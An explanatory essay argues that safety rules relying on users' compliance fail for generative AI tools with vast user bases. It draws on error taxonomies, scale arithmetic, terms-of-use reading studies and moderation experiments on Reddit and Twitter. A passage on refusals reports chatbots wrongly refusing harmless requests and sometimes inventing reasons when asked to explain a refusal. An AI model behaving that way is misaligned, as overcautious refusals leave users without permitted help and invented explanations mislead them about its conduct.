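# User compliance with safety rules for generative AI tools: why it is unreliable at scale, and the evidence

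## How safety measures come to depend on users, and why scale matters

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, images, video or computer code on request. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot from OpenAI. These tools can do harm. A chatbot may invent a court case, an image generator may put a real person's face on a naked body, and a program with access to someone's computer may delete the wrong files. Companies, employers, courts and legislators have responded with safety measures, many of which are instructions to users, such as not to commit fraud with the tool, to give their true date of birth, to disclose when a picture is AI-made, and to check an answer before relying on it.

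Whether such instructions work depends on how people behave and how many users there are. An instruction that nearly everyone follows may be good enough in an office of fifty but inadequate for a tool with hundreds of millions of users, because even a small share of them is a large number of people. This argument from scale is easy to overstate.

### Two kinds of measure

A *user-dependent measure* is a safety measure that works only if the user follows a rule. One example is the small print under a chatbot's text box reminding people that answers can be wrong and that they should check the important ones.

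A *provider-side measure* is built into the tool or run by the provider, and it works whether or not the user cooperates. For example, when a chatbot refuses to give a recipe for nerve gas, the refusal takes effect even if the person asking intends harm.

Many safety measures depend partly on the provider and partly on the user. An AI agent, for example, is a model that carries out tasks with software instead of only answering questions, and many agents show a *permission prompt* that asks the user to approve an action before they take it. The provider's software enforces the pause, but the user has to judge whether the action is safe. If the user clicks "yes" without reading, the prompt only delays the action. An *acceptable use policy*, the provider's binding list of forbidden uses, depends entirely on users if the provider does nothing to enforce it. It gains a provider-side part once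 the provider scans for forbidden uses and closes accounts. For any mixed measure, it helps to identify which part stops working when the user stops cooperating.

The *compliance rate* is the number of times the user follows a rule divided by the number of times the rule applies. A *breach* is any time the rule applies and the user does not follow it, whatever the reason.

### Why people break rules

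The reason for a breach matters, because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, separates unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. It divides errors into slips and lapses (a person knows what to do but fails to do it) and mistakes (a person does the wrong thing, believing it is right).

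Someone who does not know the rule makes a mistake in this sense, and the remedy is instruction and training. Forgetting is a lapse, which happens in routine tasks to people who know the routine well. HSE says that training cannot eliminate lapses, but better design can make them rarer. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish regulator HSA, describes people on "auto-pilot" and also recommends design. If a video creator knows she should label AI-made clips but forgets to tick the box, explaining the policy again will not help her much, but an upload form that requires an answer before it proceeds probably will.

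Fatigue looks like forgetting, but the remedy is to reduce the demands on users, and another reminder adds to them. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, a guide for employers, lists tired staff, high workload and constant interruptions among the factors behind human failure. A related problem is *habituation*, in which people pay less attention to a warning or prompt as it is repeated.

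Users also break rules deliberately. HSE describes these violations as usually well-meaning, committed by people who want to get the job done efficiently, often with badly designed equipment or under unworkable rules. *Human factors*, from the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, similarly gives the typical aims of a violation as finishing a task or simplifying it. One cause is convenience. Checking every reference in a chatbot's answer can take an hour, and the answer looks fine, so the remedy is to make the safe way quicker. Another cause is a conflict of incentives. A twelve-year-old who gives her real age loses the account she wants. She already understands the rule, so explaining it won't help. The remedy is to change what she loses by telling the truth, or to stop relying on her word.

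Finally, some people intend the harm. NOPSEMA distinguishes sabotage from human error and leaves it to disciplinary procedures. That is sensible on an oil platform, where the employer knows who everyone is. But an anonymous user of a free tool may only have their account closed, and may be able to open another in five minutes.

HSE warns that a single failure can have several causes at once. In one case from its guide, a reversing manure spreader crushed a farm worker. The tractor had no rear-view mirrors, the ground was muddy, the soles of the worker's boots had worn smooth, and everyone on the farm believed that nothing would happen so long as everyone took care. The categories show how little a rule can do by itself. It informs people who did not know and may deter a few who were tempted, but it changes almost nothing for people who are forgetful, tired or determined.

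### The argument from scale

The argument against relying on users runs as follows.

1. Rules reach users unevenly. Some people never see a rule, and others misread it or forget it.
2. Some users will therefore breach any given rule, and others will breach it for convenience, for gain or on purpose.
3. Unless the compliance rate rises as a tool spreads, the number of breaches grows with the number of users.
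4. For some harms, a few breaches are enough to do serious damage.
5. So for those harms, a user-dependent measure that serves well in a small group will fail in a very large one.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for the first step. The study gave 960 American participants invented scenarios and asked what might go wrong. About 27% of the responses mentioned made-up answers, and about 28% mentioned poor-quality output. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, although it is prominent among publicly reported incidents. When participants explained their opinion of the technology's abilities, more than half of the explanations contained nothing negative, and one participant called AI "non biased and fact based". Nearly all participants (93%) already used at least one generative AI tool. The design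 may exaggerate how often people overlook malicious use, since most scenarios asked them to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves acting maliciously. Knowing about a danger also doesn't mean knowing a safety rule or following it, but a person who thinks that chatbots give only facts has little reason to obey an instruction to check their answers.

The third step depends on a condition that may not hold. Compliance may improve as a technology matures and people learn how it behaves, or it may worsen because early users tend to be keen and well informed and later ones less so. OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that its user base is becoming more global and more diverse, so a single set of rules must reach more kinds of reader. That is a reason to doubt that compliance will rise by itself, but it is hardly proof that compliance will fall.

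About a billion people now use generative AI tools. In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI claimed more than one billion users a week across its products in September 2026. It has since claimed 1.2 billion for ChatGPT alone, although a person with several accounts or devices can count more than once, according to the company's own research, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Microsoft estimates the share of the world's working-age population that uses any generative AI product. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported 18.8% for the second quarter in *微软报告* (2026). The world has a little over five billion people aged 15 to 64, so that is also roughly a billion users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026)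 explains that Microsoft scales up usage data from its own platforms, which have weak coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China. The two companies' figures are not fully consistent, since one chatbot should not have more users in a week than all such tools have in a quarter, even allowing for people outside working age, but the difference hardly matters here.

### The arithmetic

The expected number of breaches is a product of three things:

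**Expected breaches = users × relevant occasions per user × (1 − compliance rate)**

If a tool had 100 million users and each had to follow a certain rule 10 times a month, the rule would apply a billion times a month. Even if users complied 99.9% of the time, a far higher rate than most rule-makers would hope for, they would break the rule one million times a month.

If the tool grows to a billion users and nothing else changes, the figure is ten million. Keeping it at one million would require 99.99% compliance. The middle term is also rising, since OpenAI's figures show that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it.

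The total number of breaches doesn't show who commits them. In one version of the example, every user forgets the rule one time in a thousand, or once in a little over eight years. In another, 99 million users always comply and the other million ignore the rule one time in ten. Both versions produce exactly a million breaches a month. In the first, the breaches come from ordinary forgetfulness, and the remedy is better design. In the second, they come from a distinct group with some reason to disobey. A provider that knows only its overall compliance rate cannot tell which situation it faces.

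Some harms do not need adding up, because one case is bad enough. A crippling attack on a hospital's computers would be an example. What matters then is the chance of at least one. Suppose each of N users has the same small chance, q, of committing such a misuse within a year, and suppose that users act independently. The chance that a particular user does not do it is 1 − q, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)^N, and so:

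**Chance of at least one severe misuse = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

Let q be one in 100 million, again an invented figure.

| Users | Expected severe misuses a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

A harm so unlikely that a small provider could reasonably ignore it is almost certain to happen at a large one because it has more users, even if each user is no more dangerous.

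The assumption of independence is false because people copy each other. When somebody posts a working method for misusing a tool, many others try it in the same week. If severe misuses came only in batches of fifty, an average of ten a year would mean one batch every five years or so. The chance of any misuse in a given year would then drop from near certainty to about 18%, but a year with any misuse would have at least fifty cases. The formula for this chance also leaves out the provider's reaction, since a company that sees the first case may block the second. The formula for expected breaches avoids these problems, because an average is the same whether or not people copy each other, but it doesn't show how the breaches cluster.

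### Most users are harmless

These numbers could make the public look worse than it is. Most people who open a chatbot surely want help with something like a letter or a recipe and have no wish to do what the rules forbid. OpenAI's usage data are consistent with this. *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that, outside work, the largest category of use is "asking", which means seeking information or clarification. This is weak evidence about misuse, since the category could include questions about poisons as well as recipes. Most breaches are surely harmless too, such as sharing an AI picture of a cat without a label or failing to check an answer about the capital of Peru.

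For minor harms the reply is largely right, and a count of a million breaches doesn't prove that a rule has failed. Total harm is the number of breaches multiplied by the average harm of each, so a million breaches that each do almost no harm may still do very little in total. If the number of users grows tenfold, breaches and benefits both grow tenfold, and the risk per person stays the same. A rule can still be well worth having. If half of all users would behave well anyway and a rule raises that to 90%, a single line of text has prevented four-fifths of the breaches.

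The same reply is also a reason to be suspicious of high compliance rates. If every prompt counts as an occasion, a rule against designing biological weapons has a compliance rate of very nearly 100%, but almost none of that compliance is due to the rule. Measuring a rule's effect requires comparing behaviour with and without it, preferably among people who might otherwise have broken it.

The reply does not work for severe harms, because the average risk per user already takes the harmless majority into account. Suppose that 999,999 users in every million would never try to attack a hospital. Among a billion users, that leaves a thousand who would. If each of them has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the average chance across all billion users is one in 100 million, which is the figure in the table. Those thousand are also the people an acceptable use policy is least likely to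 influence.

A second gap in the reply is that it covers only people who *want* to do something forbidden, and some serious harms don't require that. A well-meaning engineer can lose a company's database by approving an agent's command without reading it. When the danger is carelessness, the group at risk is the well-meaning majority.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This reduced N in the formula, so preventing the severe case did not depend on all users following the rules. The drawback is that honest security staff outside the group can't use those capabilities.

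The same formula applies to provider-side measures, so they can fail at scale too. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts would lower q to one in ten billion, but a billion users would still create a 9.5% chance of at least one severe misuse each year. Often nobody knows how well a filter works. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on responsible generative AI and found many tests for bias and toxic language but few for privacy, deepfakes or the failures of agents.

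### The hierarchy of controls

The preference for measures that do not rely on people has a long history in occupational safety, where it takes the form of a ranking. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, gives five levels in order of general effectiveness:

1. *Elimination* removes the hazard, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
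2. *Substitution* replaces it with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink in place of solvent-based ink.
3. *Engineering controls* keep the hazard away from the worker with barriers, ventilation or modified equipment.
4. *Administrative controls* change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on access.
5. *Personal protective equipment* means gloves, hard hats, respirators and the like.

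The top three levels rank higher because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". Rules and protective equipment need continual effort from workers and their supervisors, and a respirator protects workers only if they wear it properly every time. *Managing human reliability*, from the Western Australian Department of Mines and Petroleum, connects the ranking to the causes of error. It classes actions aimed at the individual as administrative and says they do not address every type of error. CDC still recommends the lower levels while better controls are being prepared, and it requires employers to provide protective equipment where nothing else brings exposure down to a safe level.

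For generative AI, elimination would mean leaving a dangerous ability out of a model, and substitution would mean offering the public a safer model. A filter is an engineering control, an acceptable use policy is an administrative control, and a user's own check of the output is loosely comparable to personal protective equipment such as safety glasses. CDC's criteria for a good engineering control also apply fairly well to AI. The control should be part of the original design, need little action from users, prevent them from tampering with it, and not interfere with their work. A chatbot that refuses innocent medical questions interferes with users' work, and a model that anyone can download and modify does not prevent tampering.

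The analogy is weaker in other respects. Printers could change their ink because printing did not depend on the solvent. In a general-purpose model, the hazard is often the product itself, because the same skill can find security flaws for someone who wants to repair them or exploit them. CDC counts limits on access as administrative controls, since a sign on a door depends on people heeding it, but a limit that a provider enforces in software works like an engineering control. A broken machine guard endangers the workers at one machine, whereas a trick that defeats a chatbot's filter works for everyone who learns it until the provider repairs the filter, which fixes the problem for all users at once.

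The largest difference is in the people involved. Factory workers obey safety rules mostly to protect themselves, and few of them want an accident. An AI user's breach often harms somebody else, and a few users intend that harm. An employer can also train its staff, watch them work and send them home. Rules are most likely to work under these conditions, yet CDC still ranks them fourth out of five types of safety control. A provider with a billion users has no such authority over most of them, only terms of use that most people accept without reading.

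## Terms of use that people accept without reading

A chatbot's rules bind its users by contract. People usually accept the terms of service by ticking a box or pressing a button when they open an account, which lawyers call a *clickwrap*. This counts as acceptance even if they never opened the terms. The legal scholar Mark Lemley wrote in 2006 that every court to consider a clickwrap had enforced it, and *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) still cites that finding for American law. Jonathan Obar, a communication researcher, argues in ProMarket that the clickwrap's design helps people get past the terms quickly.

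Users accept the acceptable use policy as part of the same contract. Some providers list forbidden uses in the terms themselves, and others list them in a separate document that the terms refer to. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, contrasts both with a model card, a technical document in which a developer may describe uses that a model is unsuitable for. A model card is not an enforceable contract, so a user who ignores it is not in breach.

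Finding all the rules takes effort. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, collected the 21 documents containing the terms that applied to European consumers of six chatbots in November 2025. Only Mistral, the French provider, had put all its terms in one document. The link to the terms of Microsoft's Copilot led to a marketing page. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, saved 51 web pages for 14 American tools in late 2024 and found material about content rules or their enforcement on 44 of them. Nine of the tools had some of this material on help pages, so a user who read the full terms of service could still miss part of it.

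The terms can also change after the user accepts them. Newman and Sawicki examined terms downloaded between January and May 2025 for 86 generative AI tools. In 76 of the 86, the provider expressly reserved the right to change the terms without the user's agreement, and 47 allowed changes without meaningful notice. Some providers promised only to update the "last revised" date at the top of the page. The six large services that Pandit and colleagues studied, by contrast, gave users 30 days to accept new terms or leave.

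### What the policies forbid

Klyman's survey shows how varied these policies were in April 2024. He counted 127 different forbidden uses across 30 developers' policies. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each explicitly banned in 26 policies. Twenty-one policies explicitly banned harm to children, and only seven explicitly banned weapons. Policies with short lists still prohibited more than they named, because all 30 also banned illegal content.

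*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five of the largest providers in November 2025 and found that they still differed. The table shows some of the categories compared.

| Specifically forbidden | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endangering children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
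| Inciting violence or hatred | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking computer systems | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Spreading misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Developing weapons | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |

A dash means that Davidson and colleagues found no specific rule in the policies they read. The provider doesn't necessarily allow the activity, since breaking into someone's computer is illegal anyway.

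### Duties that users take on

The policies required some actions from users as well as forbidding others. OpenAI's terms required human review when a customer automated important decisions, such as those about housing, employment, credit or medical care. Anthropic's required both human oversight and disclosure to the people affected, while DeepSeek's had no such requirement. The minimum age was often 18, but OpenAI set it at 13. In Gao and colleagues' earlier sample, eight of the 14 tools forbade users to pass off AI output as human work.

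Users' broadest duty is to ensure that the chatbot's output complies with the rules. All six services in the study by Pandit and colleagues made users solely responsible for this, and none explained how to do it. Users control the prompt, but the output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions that the provider adds to each conversation.

Users can read and understand a rule against infringing copyright, intend to follow it, and still break it. Of the 86 sets of terms that Newman and Sawicki read, 36 required users to promise that their use of the tool would not infringe anyone's intellectual property. But someone who asks for a logo has no practical way of knowing whether the result closely resembles an existing one, and Newman and Sawicki consider infringement difficult or even impossible for users to anticipate.

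Breaking the terms could be expensive. Seventy-five of the 86 sets of terms required the user to *indemnify* the provider, which means covering the provider's losses from certain legal claims, and in 64 of those, breaking the terms was one of the triggers. Only two providers offered users any protection against claims that the output infringed copyright. The terms were not always drafted carefully. Those of Janitor AI, a chatbot service, appear to send disputes to the courts of "Netherlands County", California, which doesn't exist. Newman and Sawicki suspect that an AI tool wrote them.

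A provider's marketing can also conflict with its terms. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms said its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Most of those people probably broke no rule, since asking a question is not the same as diagnosis or treatment. But anyone unsure what the terms allowed would have found the advertising much more easily than the terms.

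### How many people read the terms

The best field evidence predates generative AI. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

An earlier version of the paper, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), describes the method in more detail but uses a smaller sample. Households had let a research company install a program that recorded every web page they visited and for how long. The researchers separated likely buyers from casual visitors, for instance by whether they started to pay, and counted the licence as opened if it stayed on the screen for at least one second. In typical visits to online software shops that included the licence page, people spent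 a median of 29 seconds on it. The average licence was 2,277 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read.

These shoppers could ignore the licence because the researchers had left out companies that made buyers click "I agree". Chatbot users often have to click, which could in principle make them look at the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested a situation closer to this. They asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network invented for the experiment. Participants could accept the privacy policy through a "quick join" button without opening it, and 74% did. All participants then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms included clauses about sharing data with employers and the National Security Agency, and one requiring users to hand over their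 first-born child as payment. Most participants (93%) agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

A later version of the experiment recruited 500 people aged 50 and over. According to York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022), 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. 83% accepted terms that obliged them to give up an organ (Public Citizen, *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*). Older people were therefore not much more careful in this setting, although they spent longer on the terms, about 81 seconds.

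About a quarter of the NameDrop participants opened the privacy policy, compared with a fraction of 1% of software shoppers who opened a licence. The documents and screens differed, and people who know they are in a study may be more attentive, so I would not treat either figure as the rate for chatbots. Making the terms easier to notice seems to do little by itself to get more people to read them. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler used browsing data on software shoppers and found that displaying a licence more prominently hardly affected how many people read it.

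In the 2009 version of their paper, Bakos and colleagues found that too few buyers read licences to support the *informed-minority hypothesis*, an economic defence of unread contracts. The hypothesis holds that a few careful buyers, by refusing bad terms, can push sellers to offer good terms to everyone. Bakos and colleagues estimated that one favourable term, technical support, cost a seller about 20% of the product's price. A seller that drops the term saves that amount on every sale and loses, at worst, the buyers who read the licence, so dropping it is profitable unless readers make up about a fifth of all buyers. In the data, only about 0.1% of buyers read the licence. Even a large enough minority of careful readers would not make safety rules work, because one user's reading doesn't make another user obey.

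### Not reading a rule and breaking it

These studies measured whether people opened a document, how long they spent on it and whether they noticed something absurd in it. They show that most users will not learn a rule from the terms, but a compliance rate can't be inferred from that, and none of the studies counted breaches. The shoppers' browsing records showed which web pages they visited but not how they used the software afterwards, and the NameDrop participants had no real network to use, so they could not break its rules.

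Many rules forbid things that most users, as Klyman also notes, have no wish to do. Failure to read matters more when a rule is hard to guess. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, prohibited customers from automatically posting its model's output anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked injury. Klyman notes that a robotics company turning spoken instructions into robot commands might have broken this rule. Well-meaning users could easily do either of these things without suspecting a problem. Many people also use several AI products with different policies, which Klyman expects to cause accidental misuse. The natural remedy is to display the unusual rule at the point of use, which researchers have tested on Reddit.

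### Learning the rules from refusals

In practice, many users first meet a content rule when a tool refuses a request. Gao and colleagues studied what happens next by analysing 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. They focused on creative work such as stories and pictures. The users' examples suggested that the tools generally blocked plainly malicious requests, such as those for pornography, scams or hate speech.

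The complaints were mostly about harmless requests. One user could not ask for a "headshot", apparently because the filter treated the word as a reference to a shooting. Copilot's image generator refused another user's request for Batman and Catwoman getting married but accepted the same request with Nightwing and Starfire, who are also copyrighted characters. Users reported wrongful refusals and inconsistent decisions for five of the six tools. Chatbots sometimes invented a reason when users asked them to explain a refusal. One person said recovering a banned account had taken five months, and another had stopped using ChatGPT's image generator for fear of triggering more warnings.

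People therefore learn the rules poorly from refusals. A person who gets different answers to similar requests can't work out what the policy forbids, and may conclude that it is arbitrary. The filter can still stop malicious requests, even if users learn nothing from it.

Reddit posts cannot show how often any of this happens. People with a complaint are more likely to post than people whose picture came out fine, and people who get around a filter have a reason to keep quiet. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, and the filters may have improved since.

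### What unread terms still do

A contract can still be useful when nobody reads it. The terms of all six services that Pandit and colleagues examined let the provider suspend or close the account of a user who breaks the rules, even if the user never read them. Providers can also publicly threaten to suspend users, as xAI did when it said it would suspend people who made sexual images of real people with its chatbot Grok.

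The terms also help a provider in court, by supporting its claims against users or limiting their claims against it. They may also affect disputes that never reach court, because a user who discovers an unfavourable clause may give up. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found that consumers tend to treat a contract's wording as final, even after learning about laws that protect them from deception.

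Klyman describes how developers also use their policies internally, building their models around the same lists. OpenAI removed some material that violated its policies from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic tested whether Claude was wrongly treating harmless prompts as violations of its policy. These uses require only the provider's own engineers to read the policy, which they presumably do.

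I think this reply justifies having terms, but it doesn't show that they make users behave. Providers close an account only after at least one breach, and a single breach may be enough to cause severe harm. An indemnity determines who pays for damage rather than preventing it, and most individuals could not pay for a large loss anyway. Klyman expects acceptable use policies to restrain companies, which have lawyers and fear lawsuits, but not to change the average individual's behaviour much.

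### What a count of bans can show

It is tempting to judge compliance by the number of accounts that a provider closes. But that number depends on the provider's behaviour as well as the users':

**Accounts banned = accounts in breach × share detected × share of those banned + accounts banned by mistake**

A tool with a billion accounts might ban 100,000 of them in a year, all correctly. That count is consistent with 200,000 offending accounts (0.02% of the total) if the provider detects and bans half of them, or ten million (1%) if it detects and bans one in a hundred. A rise in bans from one year to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

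In an extreme case from Klyman's survey, Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, which does not show that every user obeyed it. Of 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, ten disclosed some general details about enforcement, and only eight said whether users could appeal.

Google now describes how it enforces the policy. Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, and Google notifies confirmed violators. If someone violates the policy repeatedly, Google may restrict their use of the AI tools or their whole Google account. Users can appeal. A count of restricted accounts would therefore leave out most people who broke a rule once and stopped after the notice, even though enforcement had worked for them.

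Counts of refused requests have similar problems. ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images related to American political campaigns before the 2024 election, according to a figure cited by Gao and colleagues. This is good evidence that the filter blocked some requests, but it doesn't show how many people made them, since one persistent user can account for dozens, or how many other requests got through. To estimate compliance, a provider would have to take a random sample of conversations, have people check them against the policy and publish the share that broke it. Even that estimate wouldn't cover what users did with the output elsewhere.

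### Models that anyone can download

All of these powers depend on the provider running the tool. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey did this with their main models and still forbade certain uses, typically in a licence. When someone runs such a model themselves, the developer has no account to suspend and normally can't see what they do with it.

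It is also uncertain whether developers could enforce the restrictions in court. The licences rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. Klyman also cites an argument that the restrictions lose their force when one recipient passes the model to another, because the first has no duty to enforce them against the second and the developer cannot sue the second. Newman and Sawicki report that Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson concluded that AI use restrictions in general will not succeed in controlling how people use powerful models.

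Surprisingly, the downloadable models had longer lists of forbidden uses, averaging 24.5 against 20 for the rest. One reason Klyman gives is that many of their developers copy a standard licence with a long list. Another is that the average excludes developers without any policy. He also suggests that a prohibition may burden a developer less when the developer has no means of enforcing it.

The licences may still influence businesses. Klyman thinks companies will probably comply because of the legal risk, although he gives no measurements. Some customers use downloadable models through a cloud host, which can monitor them and close their accounts. But a host's own policies may differ from the developer's, and Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built the tools to enforce each developer's rules. Amazon's cloud service alone offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself.

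## Posting the rules on Reddit: what visible rules changed

Hardly anyone opens the terms of use, so a provider that wants people to know a rule could show it to them just before they might break it. Researchers have tested this on Reddit, a site made up of more than 100,000 discussion forums called *subreddits*. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules and remove posts and comments that break them.

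### The experiment in r/science

The subreddit r/science, which had about 13 million subscribers in 2016, hosts discussions of journal articles. Its rules are so strict that moderators remove comments for joking. When Stephen Hawking answered questions there in 2015, people mocked his medical condition, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*.

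In August and September 2016 the social scientist J. Nathan Matias ran a field experiment with the moderators of r/science. He published the full results in 2019 and summarised them the same year in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*. For 29 days, his software pinned a short message to the top of some discussions, chosen at random. The message listed what moderators would remove (jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice) and ended with "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators altered the forum's code so that they could not tell which discussions carried the message, because knowing might have affected their decisions. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions, with 18,264 comments from newcomers (people commenting in the forum for the first time). A newcomer's comment counted as compliant if the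 moderators did not remove it.

Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The message raised that chance by 8.4 percentage points, to about 61%. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

Counting removals is a reasonable measure of compliance only where moderators are thorough, and on Reddit they usually aren't. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied the 97 most popular subreddits and estimated that in 2016 moderators removed only one in twenty comments that broke widely accepted norms. Moderators of r/science, however, had removed roughly half of newcomer comments in the month before the experiment, so a comment that stayed up there had probably passed some scrutiny. Removals also include both jokes and threats, so the 8.4-point improvement doesn't show that harassment fell.

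Matias also points out that the software recorded only people who commented, so the message may have made newcomers behave better or attracted better-behaved newcomers. Either effect helps a forum, but a company that wants its existing users to behave better would benefit only from the first.

### A higher compliance rate with more breaches

Together, the two results mean that the message improved the compliance rate but increased the number of breaches by 40%. Out of 100 newcomer comments without the message, 52.5 comply and 47.5 are breaches. With the message, there are 170 comments, of which 103.5 comply and 66.5 are breaches. Given these compliance rates, breaches increase whenever participation grows by more than about 21% (47.5 ÷ 39.1 = 1.21). If participation had stayed the same, the message would have reduced breaches by 18%.

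This calculation is only an illustration, because it multiplies two averages that need not apply to the same comments. Matias's original analysis used separate statistical models to estimate compliance from individual comments and participation from whole discussions. Most discussions had no newcomer comments. The true number of breaches would be higher than 66.5 if the extra newcomers gathered in discussions where moderators removed more than usual, and lower if they gathered in calmer discussions. Matias says only that the total number of removed newcomer comments "may also have increased".

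The original analysis, Matias (2016), also counted removals directly, but it covered all commenters and included automatic removals. In ordinary discussions, the message increased removals by 36.1% and comments by 57.1%. Removals per comment therefore fell by about 13% while total removals rose, as in the calculation.

In question-and-answer sessions with scientists, however, a pinned message reduced newcomer comments by about 65% and all removals by 28.6%. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only 24 sessions. The message was also longer than the one used in ordinary discussions and did not mention the number of moderators. The published study appears to exclude these sessions, since it covers 2,190 discussions and the original analysis covered 2,214. The 70% increase in participation therefore applies to ordinary discussions, and posting rules can also reduce participation.

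The experiment still benefited the forum, even though breaches increased. The forum gained about 51 acceptable newcomer comments for every 19 additional ones that broke the rules. Moderators removed the rule-breaking comments, so the downside was mostly extra work for volunteers. Without moderators, those comments would have stayed up. The result also strengthens the argument about scale, because breaches can increase even as the compliance rate rises if the number of users grows fast enough.

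### Why the message may have worked

Matias explains the effect through social norms, which psychologists define as people's beliefs about what others consider acceptable. A newcomer to r/science may reasonably assume that jokes are welcome, as they are in much of Reddit. The message corrects that assumption as the newcomer is deciding what to write. Its threat of removal is also believable because it mentions some 1,200 people who can carry it out.

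The same information may explain why more people joined in. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* suggests that newcomers who see the rules are more confident that their comments will be acceptable and that nobody will abuse them for commenting. People who stay quiet for fear of insults have a reason to comment if moderators promise to remove insults.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because every message in the ordinary discussions combined the rules, the penalty and the number of moderators. A message with the same rules but no moderators to enforce them might have worked nearly as well, or hardly at all.

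### Asking people to reconsider an offensive reply

Twitter (now X) tried a more selective approach, interrupting only people who were about to send something offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), by Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, reports a six-week experiment with 219,052 users who had written at least one offensive reply in English. An algorithm scored each reply before it appeared. If the score was high enough, users in the test group saw their reply again and could send, edit or delete it, while users in the control group saw no prompt. Users saw at most two prompts a day.

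Users in the test group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, an average of 5.8 each compared with 6.2. They did not write significantly fewer replies overall, so the drop didn't just come from people replying less. But the roughly 109,500 people in the test group still sent about 635,000 offensive replies in six weeks. At the control group's rate, they would have sent about 679,000.

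People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and three were worse. In 18 cases the user had disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. These disguises could slightly exaggerate the main result, because the algorithm the researchers used to count offensive replies may have missed some of them.

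The prompt also had some effect on later replies. Users who received prompts were 12.9% less likely to write a fifth reply that qualified for one. But they cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and fewer at later ones, and they became more likely to send the reply unchanged. This looks like habituation, although Katsaros and colleagues note that some users may have reconsidered their words before the later prompts appeared.

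### Showing the rule while people write

Reddit later added Post Guidance, a feature that builds the rules into the page where people write their posts. Moderators specify a text pattern that a post must contain or avoid. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title has to end with a question mark. If a draft breaks a rule, the writer sees a message, and moderators can also set the rule to block the post until the writer fixes it.

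*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the feature with 97,616 people who began to write a post in one of 33 subreddits in the summer of 2023. Two of the four researchers worked for Reddit. Half of the people, chosen at random, had Post Guidance, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days. The two groups were almost the same size, so their totals can be compared directly.

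| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
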